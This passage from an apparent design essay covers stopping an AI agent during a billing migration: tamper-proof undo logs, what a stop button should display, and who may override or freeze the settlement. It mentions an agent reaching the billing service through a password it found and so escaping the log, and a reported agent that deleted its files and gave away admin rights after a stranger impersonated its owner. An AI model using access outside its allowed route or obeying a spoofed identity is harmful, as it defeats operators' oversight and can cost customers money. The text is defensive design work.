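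Undoing the steps also depends on a log that the agent can't change or bypass. If the agent has a second route to the billing service, such as a password it found in a file, the log will be incomplete. The program will undo only the logged steps and wrongly report that the customer's account is in order. Comparing the balances with the expected total catches some of these cases but not, for example, an email sent through another provider.

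Finally, the program continues to act after someone orders the agent to stop. An operator who sees that the agent has stopped may assume nothing else will change and start repairing the accounts by hand. Two people or programs may then withdraw the same £200. The stop button should show both that the agent has stopped and what the program will still do, for instance "Agent stopped. Move 17 is still open and will be undone at 15:40 unless you choose otherwise."

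### Who may override the settlement

An order to stop the agent and an order to stop the settlement need different rules. Stopping the agent does little harm if the settlement works, so the company can let many people do it. Stopping the settlement can leave the £400 in place, so that decision requires somebody who understands the consequences. California made a similar distinction for oil refineries after a fire in 2012. Any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one.

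For the billing move, the rules could be as follows:

| Decision | Who may take it | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Anyone working on the migration | The agent continues |
| Finish the move instead of undoing it | The operator on duty | The program undoes the move after 15 minutes |
| Decide what to do after the email has gone out | The operator on duty | The old account stays, and the case goes to the head of billing after an hour |
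| Freeze the settlement as well | The operator on duty, with a written reason | The freeze stays, and the case goes to the head of billing after an hour |
| Start the agent again | The operator on duty, after reading the settlement report | The agent stays stopped |

The program can safely wait 15 minutes only because of the hold on the new account. If the new service doesn't offer holds, the customer can spend £400 while the program waits. In that case, the program should undo the move immediately, unless the operator, when ordering the stop, chose to finish the move.

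A freeze is necessary when the settlement program may be faulty, or when investigators need to see the accounts exactly as the agent left them. The freeze shouldn't expire automatically, because a faulty program would then resume while nobody was watching. But it needs a deadline after which a more senior person has to take over, or a customer's account could stay on hold for weeks because the operator who froze it is away.

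The system must also check who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed their display name to the owner's. A false order to stop a billing agent would lose the company a few minutes' work, but a false order to finish a move or freeze its settlement could cost a customer or the company £200. All these orders should therefore go through the company's normal login, never through a message the agent has to interpret. The agent should not be able to give any of these orders, though it may add a note to the record if it knows something the operator should consider.
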